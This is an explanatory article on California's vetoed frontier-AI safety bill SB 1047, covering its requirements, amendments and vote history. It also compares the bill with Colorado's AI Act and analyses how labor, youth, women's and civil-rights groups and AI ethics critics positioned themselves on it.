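# How AI ethics and civil-rights advocates regarded California's SB 1047

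## The two state bills of 2024 and the groups that argued over them

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill meant to prevent disasters caused by the largest AI models. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required companies that train the most expensive models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic dangers before release, and answer to the state's attorney general if they were careless.

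People who work on the social effects of AI disagreed about SB 1047. Some labor, women's and youth groups backed it. Others thought it targeted the wrong harms, because AI was already affecting who got a job or an apartment, while the disasters the bill addressed had yet to happen. In the same year, Colorado enacted SB 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, to regulate the use of AI in such decisions. Both measures concern AI, but they otherwise have little in common, and much of the later argument depends on their details.

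### What SB 1047 would have required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and required computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further, became responsible for the result if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

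From 2027, a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could have changed the bill's thresholds for computing power but not its dollar thresholds, which would have changed only with inflation. The two tests, 10^26 operations and $100 million, coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If computing became half as expensive, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, and a developer would have to use twice as much computing power before any duty began. The bill would therefore have remained limited to companies able to spend $100 million on a single training run, however cheap a given level of capability became.

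Nearly every duty in the bill referred back to "critical harm". The Legislature listed four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
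- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties", but it did exclude harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Discrimination was not on the bill's list of harms and would be hard to fit in. A hiring model that wrongly rejected a million applicants would do a great deal of damage, but a lawyer would struggle to argue that this was a grave harm to public safety comparable to a weapon that kills large numbers of people.

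The developer's duties began before training. The company had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy under its own control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests for critical harm, its safeguards, and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it, and the company would publish a redacted copy.

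Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model or use it internally except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance with these rules every year. The developer would have 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and the model runs on).

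The bill also required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off. It applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that minimum speed would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

To hold a developer liable, the attorney general would have had to show that it had breached one of these duties, not just that a catastrophe had occurred. Most of the duties amounted to taking "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. A court judging that care could consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or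 posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million floor, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. The bill did not give members of the public a similar right to sue.

SB 1047's whistleblower protections were broader than its other provisions. A developer could not prevent an employee from reporting to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or retaliate for a report, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports of unreasonable risk were protected even if the model was too small to be covered by the bill's other rules or the employer had broken no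 law. The protections also applied to contractors, and to unpaid advisors who helped assess the risk of critical harm. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

The last main part of the bill was CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and start-ups who could not afford their own. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described the bill as having established CalCompute. The bill's text would only have set up a 14-member consortium to design a framework for the cluster and report by January 2026, and only if a later state budget paid for that work.

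### The bill's course, and the amendments of August 2024

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, according to the legislative history on BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 on May 21. The Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the amendments 30 to 9 the next day. The bill went to the governor on September 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored where people used them.

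The legislature amended the bill ten times before the final votes, and the changes that came out of the Assembly's appropriations committee in mid-August were the most important for anyone trying to read the positions that advocates took. In April the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) could still describe a bill that created a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. This became the Frontier Model Division, and in August it disappeared. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, went through the changes one by one. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the organizations promoting the bill, and so had every reason to present the changes as sensible, but the final text bears out the main points:

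- The division's most important tasks, such as updating the compute threshold and regulating auditors, went to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models that grew from five members to nine.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance".
- Civil penalties for breaking the safety rules now required actual harm or an imminent threat. Executives would no longer certify compliance under penalty of perjury.
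- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model had no duties as a developer, and no agency could lower that figure.
- Developers had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions. Previously these would have gone only to the division.

Most of these changes weakened the bill, though the last gave outsiders something they had not had before. Accounts written at the time sometimes overstated the weakening. According to one carried on the website of Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group, the attorney general could sue only for an injunction, and only after a catastrophe. Under the final text, the attorney general could seek penalties once a violation posed an imminent threat, and could ask a court for an injunction before a catastrophe occurred. Retaliation against a whistleblower carried its own penalty, whether or not anyone was harmed.

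Groups that endorsed or attacked SB 1047 in June were judging an earlier version of the bill, which had a dedicated regulator and a stricter standard of care. The Senate's near-unanimous vote in May was also on that version.

### What the Colorado AI Act regulated

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act on May 17, 2024, according to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The act's text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), set no threshold for computing power. It covered any AI system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident in education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Both the developer of such a system and the business using it had to take reasonable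 care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability.

Software that scores applicants for a flat counts as high-risk if the score can change who gets the flat, because housing is on the list. The vendor must tell the landlord who buys it how it tested the software for bias and what kinds of data the software was trained on. The landlord must tell applicants about the software before the decision. Rejected applicants are entitled to the main reasons and to the type and source of the data behind them. They can also correct errors and appeal, to a human where technically feasible. A larger landlord must also run a risk-management program and assess the software's effects every year. A landlord with fewer than 50 employees can be exempt from those two duties on certain conditions, but still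 owes applicants reasonable care and notice.

SB 1047 would not have covered this tenant-screening software, because such tools cost far less than $100 million to train and losing an apartment is not a critical harm. The bill was aimed mainly at very large models that could help someone build a biological weapon. Colorado's law would not address that risk, because helping to make a pathogen is not a decision about anyone's housing or credit. Both kinds of law could in principle apply to the same product. If a landlord in Denver used a $100 million general-purpose model to rank applicants, Colorado's duties would apply to that use, and a law like California's would apply to the model itself, however it was used.

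Although the two bills covered different subjects, both left enforcement to the state attorney general. Colorado's act expressly ruled out private lawsuits under it, so an applicant who suspected discrimination would have had to rely on older civil-rights law. The act was somewhat more lenient toward companies in that a business gained a presumption that it had used reasonable care if it complied with the act's specific requirements. Under California's bill, a good protocol would only have been one consideration among several.

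Colorado's original duties never took effect. They had been postponed to June 30, 2026, but a federal court blocked enforcement in April, as Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. In May, Polis signed a replacement. According to the law firm Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, it is substantially narrower and applies to decisions from January 2027.

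### Two communities

The two groups that argued over these bills had been arguing with each other for years before 2024. One group, AI ethics advocates, consists of scholars and organizations concerned mainly with fairness, rights, labor and accountability. Many trained in law, sociology or the study of technology and society, others trained in computer science, and some came from civil-rights work. Their funding tends to come from universities and large general-purpose foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. They typically study systems already in use, such as face-recognition tools that misidentify Black suspects, and ask who has power over them and who is harmed by their mistakes.

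AI safety organizations focus mainly on catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes or enables harm on a very large scale. Their staff more often come from machine learning, mathematics or philosophy. Much of their funding has come from a few donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The largest of these donors has been Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The organizations worry about what the next generations of models will be able to do, so their evidence is often a test result or a forecast.

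These are tendencies, and some people and groups belong to both camps. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to support SB 1047, had earlier helped to draw up the Montréal Declaration, a set of AI principles that emphasizes fairness and privacy. The bill's sponsors, the outside organizations that formally promoted it, were also mixed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was an AI safety organization, Encode Justice was a youth group, and Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic issues. In the last group's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), its director, Teri Olle, backed the bill and complained that Big Tech was putting profits before the public, a complaint many AI ethics advocates could have made.

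Still, the division is visible in the text of SB 1047. Of the nine seats on the Board of Frontier Models, the bill reserved one each for experts in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. One went to industry and one to the open-source community. It reserved none for a specialist in civil rights, labor or consumer protection. Such a specialist would have needed one of the two seats for academics with expertise in AI or one of the two that the Senate Rules Committee could fill as it liked. The bill mentions ethicists, consumer advocates and labor representatives only as possible members of the consortium that was to plan CalCompute.

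## The labor, women's and youth groups that backed SB 1047

Two unions, a Latino community foundation and a youth group supported SB 1047 while it was moving through the legislature, although the bill reserved no board seat for unions or civil-rights groups and did not include discrimination among the harms it covered. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women (NOW) joined them in September 2024, when the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision.

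If groups that usually work on wages, women's rights or racial inequality thought SB 1047 worth defending, it was not only the project of people who worry about rogue AI. How much their endorsements show depends on what each group argued and how it came to support the bill. Sponsors routinely collect endorsements, which can mean anything from months of work to a signature on someone else's letter.

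### Encode Justice and the turn from bail algorithms to frontier models

Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020, at age 15, to campaign against Proposition 25, a California ballot measure. It would have replaced cash bail with assessments, often made by software, of the risk of releasing each defendant. Opponents of such software feared that it would learn racial bias from past arrests, the kind of harm that AI ethics advocates study. Four years later, Encode Justice was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, a bill about biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act without human oversight.

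Encode Justice's case to the legislature was almost entirely about those newer dangers. Its statement, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April 2024, described the duties of companies developing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), from testing before release to monitoring afterwards. The group added that no public model was yet large enough to fall under the bill, that President Biden's executive order on AI already treated such models as a national-security concern, and that leading companies already followed the practices the bill promoted.

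An AI safety organization could have written the quoted passage, which contains nothing about bias, policing or schools, or about young people as a group with interests of their own. As a youth group, Encode Justice contributed more through the supporters it could recruit, and by the end of the campaign the sponsors counted more than 100 youth leaders among the bill's supporters. The obvious argument that people now in school will live longest with whatever AI companies build played little part in the committee papers.

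In public, Encode Justice used more familiar language. In an August newspaper piece, *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation*, Sunny Gandhi (2024), the group's vice president of political affairs, disputed the technology industry's claim that safety rules would drive innovation away. A reader who had never thought about AI and bioweapons could follow this argument, because companies have made the same claim about privacy and labor law.

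In both the bail campaign and its support for SB 1047, Encode Justice objected to letting an institution decide for itself that its system was safe enough to use on the public. That may be why the group saw the two issues as more closely connected than many of its potential allies did. It later shortened its name to Encode and continued to work on AI legislation.

### Economic Security California Action and the case against concentration

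Economic Security California Action is part of the Economic Security Project, a national organization known for promoting guaranteed income and opposing concentrated corporate power. In its argument for SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced, the group barely relied on the risk of catastrophe.

Training a large model requires enormous computing power, which most developers have to rent. Economic Security California Action pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, two of the most expensive things an AI business needs. The same companies also owned businesses that supplied or competed with their customers. They could therefore offer better prices to firms in which they had a stake than to everyone else, and a start-up without such a backer would struggle even if its product was good.

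The versions of the bill that committees heard between April and July 2024 would have required operators of large computing clusters, and developers selling access to covered models, to publish a uniform price schedule. They would also have barred both groups from unlawful discrimination or anticompetitive conduct when setting prices or granting access. Cluster operators could still have given free or discounted computing to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers.

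Someone could accept this argument and still think that AI-built pathogens were a fantasy. It overlaps with the safety case only because both concern the same companies. The firms that would decide whether a frontier model was safe to release were largely the ones that rented out computing hardware and owned the models. A campaigner against monopoly had reason to distrust them in either role.

The Latino Community Foundation, a California grantmaker, made a closely related argument in a letter to the Assembly, which is in the legislative record collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047*. The foundation first discussed CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, and then "fair and transparent pricing", a phrase Economic Security California Action had also used. It warned that Latino-led nonprofits and small businesses would fall behind if a handful of corporations controlled the tools. It mentioned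 safety only briefly and did not mention disasters.

In a release on the California Senate website, Wiener likewise presented CalCompute as a way for community groups, researchers and small start-ups to help develop large models. The final version of the bill provided only for planning the cluster, so groups that supported the bill because of CalCompute were relying on one of its least certain parts. The foundation had described CalCompute as if the bill would build it.

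### Unions, whistleblowers and TechEquity

The District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California was the first union listed as a supporter in the committee records, in April. The California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU California), one of the state's most powerful unions, was listed by June. The committees did not quote either union's reasons.

Whistleblower protection is the part of the bill closest to unions' usual work, and it became stronger while unions were backing the bill. In June 2024, current and former employees of companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction, and complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking about these dangers. They argued that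 ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it protects people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

The bill then had the same gap, according to the Assembly Judiciary Committee staff's analysis on CalMatters. California's Labor Code already protected workers who reported violations of law, and SB 1047 mostly repeated that protection for workers at AI developers. Amendments in July extended protection to reports of an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the state's Labor Commissioner enforce the whistleblower provisions. The open letter listed a much broader range of dangers. An engineer who discovered that a model discriminated against Black borrowers would have gained nothing from the new language, because discrimination did not count as a critical harm.

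These protections would not have reached most union members either. SEIU California represents home-care workers, janitors and public employees, very few of whom work for companies that train AI models. A bill about automated scheduling or workplace surveillance would have done more to protect them from AI. The union's support for SB 1047 looks less like a defense of members' immediate interests than a general judgment about powerful companies or a favor to allies in the legislature, though the public record does not show which.

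TechEquity Collaborative is a more striking supporter, since it works on how technology affects housing and jobs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the group's AI principles in its June analysis of SB 1047. In the first, the group demanded that people affected by AI have a say in systems that decide their access to employment, housing and health care, which were largely the subject of Colorado's act. In the second, it said developers, vendors and users of AI should have to prove that their tools do no harm, and in the third, it called for action against concentrated power.

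SB 1047 did not address the first of these, but its rules on testing and record-keeping partly addressed the second. By July, TechEquity was listed as a supporter. A group concerned mainly with present harms could thus find its own principle in the bill, although the bill applied that principle to different harms.

### The September letters

After the legislature passed SB 1047, Governor Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto it. The campaign for the bill now had only him to persuade, so it turned to organizations and individuals whose support would matter to him.

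In the first half of September, SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, which raises money for progressive women running for office, each sent Newsom a letter, as The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reported. NOW argued that California's AI safety standards would "change the world", a line that appears on its website in *One of California’s most influential unions weighs in on AI safety bill* (2024). The point about California's influence is sound, since most of the leading AI companies are based there and a rule for them is close to a rule for the industry. But the same argument would support almost any AI law the state might pass, including one on discrimination, so it does little to explain why this bill mattered to women in particular.

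A larger group of performers followed on September 24 with an open letter under the name "Artists for Safe AI". Deadline reported 125 Hollywood signatories, including Jane Fonda, Shonda Rhimes and Pedro Pascal. By the end of the month, the sponsors counted more than 180 artists.

SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, had spent the year on two bills about digital replicas, which it announced Newsom had signed at its headquarters. One requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a digital copy of them, and the other protects the likenesses of performers who have died. The artists distinguished SB 1047 from these bills, telling Newsom in their letter that it was about protecting everyone, artists or not.

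The artists who signed the letter relied on the industry's own experts and did not claim to have judged the technical risk themselves. In passages that GovTech reprinted from the *Los Angeles Times*, they wrote that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction, and that "billionaire opponents" dismissed these threats while leading engineers and academics warned about them. They told the governor that the bill had passed with overwhelming majorities (roughly three to one in each house) and that a poll showed 77 percent of Californians in favor. Much like Encode Justice in August, they combined a claim about catastrophe with an older complaint about rich men who resist regulation.

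Some of them gave more specific reasons. The actor Sean Astin, who had recently earned a master's degree in public administration, sent Newsom a separate letter. The Verge reported that he argued SB 1047 was still necessary because none of the other AI bills Newsom had signed regulated the very largest models and the computing clusters behind them. Frances Fisher, a member of SAG-AFTRA's negotiating committee, told the same outlet that the acting community cared about safe AI development as well as the protections it had just won. The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024) nevertheless introduced the appeal through the deepfake laws, as if SB 1047 were another bill of the same kind, and many readers probably saw it that way.

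In a joint letter dated September 19 and published by the National Association of Voice Actors, or NAVA (2024), several organizations asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013. AB 2013 required developers of generative AI to post information about their training data, which mattered to voice actors because their recordings might be in it. The organizations opened by praising Newsom's record on women's rights, climate change and vulnerable communities. They apparently saw no conflict between a transparency law for present grievances and a safety law for future ones. Newsom signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047.

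### Counting the register of positions

The September letters came from well-known groups. The best source for a fuller picture of the bill's supporters is the register of positions, the list of supporters and opponents that committee staff print at the end of a bill analysis. The Assembly Judiciary Committee was the last policy committee to hear SB 1047, on July 2, 2024. Its register, available through CalMatters, lists 47 supporting organizations and one individual, counting two spellings of the same laboratory as one organization.

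| Type of group | Support | Support if amended | Oppose unless amended, or "concerns" | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Youth groups | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Civil-rights organizations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy and digital-rights groups | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Community, consumer and economic groups | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety organizations | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsible-AI nonprofits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
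| Universities | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Companies, investors, trade associations and free-market groups | 22 | 0 | 4 | about 170 |

Some organizations fit more than one category. Gladstone AI, for instance, is a company, but it had written a report on catastrophic AI risk for the US State Department and could equally be counted among the AI safety organizations. Any reasonable classification shows the same overall pattern, in which AI safety organizations and companies, most of them small, made up nearly four-fifths of the supporters, and business interests made up almost all of the opposition.

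The two unions were SEIU California and the Iron Workers. The five community, consumer and economic groups were the Latino Community Foundation, TechEquity, Consumer Watchdog, the progressive network Indivisible CA StateStrong, and Economic Security Project Action, which stands in the register for its California affiliate. Without the sponsors, then, six labor, community and consumer groups supported the bill in July. The opposing list contained no union, no youth group and no civil-rights organization. (The Civil Justice Association of California, which is on it, is a business-backed group that works to limit lawsuits.)

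Three groups were prepared to support the bill if the legislature changed it: the two privacy and digital-rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, and the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group. Oakland Privacy wanted outsiders to check a developer's conclusion that its model was safe, and it wanted individuals harmed by a serious safety incident to have a limited right to sue. The legislature largely met the first request by making outside audits compulsory, but it never added the right to sue. Committee staff thought that ordinary personal-injury law should, at least in theory, already let an injured person sue a negligent developer.

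The staff wrote in the body of their analysis that Q8 Empowering Change, a nonprofit that promotes responsible and inclusive AI, would support the bill if amended, but the register lists it under "oppose unless amended". Either label fits, because the group wanted to remove everything from the bill except CalCompute. It thought the rest concentrated on distant catastrophes at the expense of immediate harms.

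The labels could also be too mild. Meta is the only organization listed under "concerns", but it told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024), and it held events in San Francisco to rally start-ups against the bill.

### The missing civil-rights groups

No major civil-rights organization appears in any column of the July register. ACLU California Action, the American Civil Liberties Union's state lobbying arm, is absent, as are the NAACP, the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. None of them appears in the April or June registers either.

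Absence from one list would prove little, because organizations have to send the committee a letter in time to appear, and some neglect to repeat it. The Iron Workers were on the list in April, missing in June and back in July, presumably without having changed their minds. But three absences in a row, by so many groups with experienced lobbyists, suggest that SB 1047 was not a priority for them. They did not fight the bill either, which they could easily have done if they had thought it seriously harmful.

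The simplest explanation for these groups' silence on SB 1047 is limited time. In the same session, the legislature was considering AB 2930, which was much closer to their usual work. That bill would have required companies to assess the effects of automated decision tools and notify the people affected. The groups' silence could reflect mild approval of SB 1047, mild disapproval or indifference, so neither side can fairly claim them as allies.

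### Did AI safety donors recruit or pay for this support?

Critics of AI safety groups have often complained that a few wealthy donors pay for the appearance of a broad movement. For SB 1047, this could mean that the sponsors recruited labor, women's and youth groups to be the bill's public face, or that these groups backed the bill because AI safety donors had given them money. There is good evidence of recruitment but only weak evidence of payment.

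The sponsors campaigned openly. On one web page, the SB 1047 coalition asked online creators to record short videos urging Newsom to sign, and offered them custom talking points, a draft script and feedback. On another, it supplied wording for a social media post and a call to the governor's office. After the veto, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thanked readers who had written to Newsom. It reported more than 4,000 calls in September and more than 7,000 signatures on a petition from Accountable Tech, a group critical of the large social media companies. These totals are evidence of the campaign's effort, but weak evidence of wider public opinion.

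Politicians and sponsors also helped present the coalition. Wiener held an online press conference with NOW, youth groups and doctors in mid-September, according to *In Dreamforce ‘stunt,’ Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*, a report carried on NOW's site. Several actors had posted videos before the artists' letter appeared, and given the offer of scripts, they may not have written their own lines. The letter seems to have had a different origin, since The Verge reported that one of the signatories wrote it.

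In one version of the July committee analysis on CalMatters, staff name 33 of the bill's 47 supporters as signatories of a single joint letter. The 33 are 21 companies and investors, 11 AI safety organizations and a university. Whoever circulated that letter was therefore responsible for most of the list of supporters. None of the eight labor, youth, community, consumer and economic groups is among the 33. Those eight came to the bill separately, and where staff quoted them at any length, the economic groups made arguments about prices and market power that were not in the joint letter.

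The order in which supporters joined points the same way. Forty-one organizations backed the bill in April, and six more had joined by July, including SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation, Consumer Watchdog and TechEquity. The base of support came from AI safety and small technology companies, while most of the later growth came from elsewhere. One would expect this if the sponsors had persuaded other kinds of groups, which is part of a sponsor's job. Economic Security California Action, which had long-standing interests of its own in the subject, probably did some of the persuading, since the Latino Community Foundation shared its language.

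Opponents organized in the same way, and with more success. Nine trade associations opposed the bill in April. By July the bill had about 170 opponents, after Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, wrote to the Assembly on behalf of dozens of them. Anyone who discounts the unions' support because somebody asked for it should also discount most of these companies' opposition.

Money is harder to trace, because nonprofit groups in the United States generally do not have to publish their donors' names. Some donors publish their grants, and Open Philanthropy has disclosed large ones to the Center for AI Safety, the research organization allied with the Action Fund that sponsored the bill. One of the three sponsors therefore did have close ties to a group funded by AI safety money, but that sponsor was openly an AI safety organization. There is no public evidence that such a donor paid SAG-AFTRA,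 NOW, SEIU California or the Latino Community Foundation to endorse SB 1047. Such payments are also implausible for the unions, which rely on dues from very large memberships and have little need for foundation grants.

The question is more serious for Encode Justice, a small organization that depends on outside funding and whose interests moved from bail algorithms toward frontier models as money for AI safety was growing. A grant from an AI safety donor could have encouraged that move, or it could have come afterward, because donors look for groups that already agree with them. To tell which, one would need to know when the money came and what the group had been planning before.

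A weaker version of the objection still holds. The September endorsements came late and required little of the endorsers. SAG-AFTRA had bargained and lobbied over digital replicas for far longer than it had paid attention to SB 1047, and NOW's best-documented argument, about California's influence, could have supported many other bills. Their letters are good evidence that large organizations with other priorities saw no conflict between those priorities and a law about catastrophic risk, but they do little to show that their members shared the sponsors' fears or would have spent much effort on the bill without being asked.

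## The critics who said SB 1047 addressed the wrong harms

Some of SB 1047's critics wanted the state to regulate AI but thought Wiener should have started with biased hiring software and deepfakes. Others objected on technical grounds, arguing that a model's danger depends on what someone does with it, so the state should regulate uses rather than models. Business groups fighting the bill soon borrowed both arguments.

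### The pause letter of 2023 and its critics

The distraction argument, the claim that focusing on catastrophic risk diverts attention or action from present harms, is older than SB 1047. It reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, according to *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*.

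The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces present harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

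They also objected to the institute's philosophy. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quoted, they called it a longtermist organization, meaning one that gives great moral weight to the far future, and associated it with hopes of colonizing space and creating trillions of digital people. Mitchell, who had moved to the AI company Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* summarized Bender's view that talk of doom helps AI companies by making them seem much more powerful than they are.

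Others made parts of the same argument. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, agreed that misinformation, safety and effects on labor were all risks. But in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they said the institute had described them wrongly. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* pointed readers to the four authors' reply and asked for laws that protected people's rights now.

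Later in 2023, hundreds of industry leaders signed a short statement from the Center for AI Safety about "the risk of extinction from AI". Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna responded in Scientific American by listing harms AI was already causing, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software.

These people were speaking before SB 1047 existed, but the organizations they criticized were also involved in the 2024 debate over the bill. The Center for AI Safety's sister group sponsored it, and the Future of Life Institute's director called the veto "incredibly disappointing" (Aguirre, 2024, *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*). Anyone who had followed the argument in 2023 had reason to see the bill as a continuation of it.

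### How the distraction argument works

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Attention and political effort are limited. A reporter who spends a week on bioweapons does not spend it on tenant screening, and a legislator can push only a few difficult bills in a year.
2. Catastrophe claims a large share of both, because a threat to everybody sounds more urgent than one wrongful arrest.
3. AI companies gain from this. Talk of superhuman machines advertises their products, and it concerns models they have not built, whereas complaints about bias concern models they are selling.
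4. People whom AI is already harming therefore get less help than they would otherwise have had.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first step. The second and fourth are causal claims, and researchers have since tested parts of them in experiments. The third is the hardest to reconcile with what happened in California. If companies gain when people worry about catastrophe, they should have been fairly relaxed about a bill on catastrophe, but Google and Meta fought it. In August 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that none of the major AI companies supported the bill.

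One could defend the third step by saying that a company can profit from sounding dangerous and still object to a law that addresses the danger. That seems to describe how some of these firms behaved, but it makes the step an argument for SB 1047, because the bill would have made companies test for the dangers that several of their leaders had been describing in public.

People often confuse the distraction argument with the simpler complaint that SB 1047 left out present harms. A second bill on discrimination would fully answer the simpler complaint but not the distraction argument, which holds that the first bill had already used up effort the second one needed. Several of the bill's critics moved between these two claims.

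### Critics who applied the argument to the bill

On March 26, 2024, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group in San Francisco, told the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a focus on catastrophic outcomes "unfortunately pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us" (EFF, 2024). The letter made this argument in one sentence. Most of the letter objected to the bill's drafting, including undefined terms such as "unsafe behavior", criminal penalties (later dropped) for developers whose safety judgments proved wrong, and records on computing customers, which officials could demand to see.

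EFF's official position was "support if amended", but its letter was less friendly than that label suggests. It proposed focusing the bill on CalCompute, a public computing project. Like Q8 Empowering Change's proposal, this would have removed the safety law from Wiener's bill.

The best-known of these critics was Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, she wrote that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said it largely ignored the demonstrable risks of misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and workforce displacement. She cited a paper on open models by Kapoor and others to support her claim that there was little evidence of advanced models causing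 mass casualties.

Lofgren objected that the bill left out those five problems, but she did not say it would take effort away from them or ask Wiener to add any of them. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study. Her remarks on present harms take up one paragraph of a three-page letter, and her conclusion would have been the same without it. She gave more space to the immaturity of safety testing, the effect on open models and the risk to California's economy. She did support CalCompute and the whistleblower protections.

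Lovely reported that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from Big Tech and venture capital, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. These ties are a reason to be curious about her motives, but discrimination and deepfakes were real problems regardless of who raised them.

Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom on August 15 to recommend a veto. One of the eight, Ro Khanna, also issued his own statement, which Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reprinted. He said he had been pushing for AI regulation to protect workers and to deal with misinformation, deepfakes and growing disparities of wealth. He agreed that legislation was needed, but thought this bill would be ineffective and would punish small businesses.

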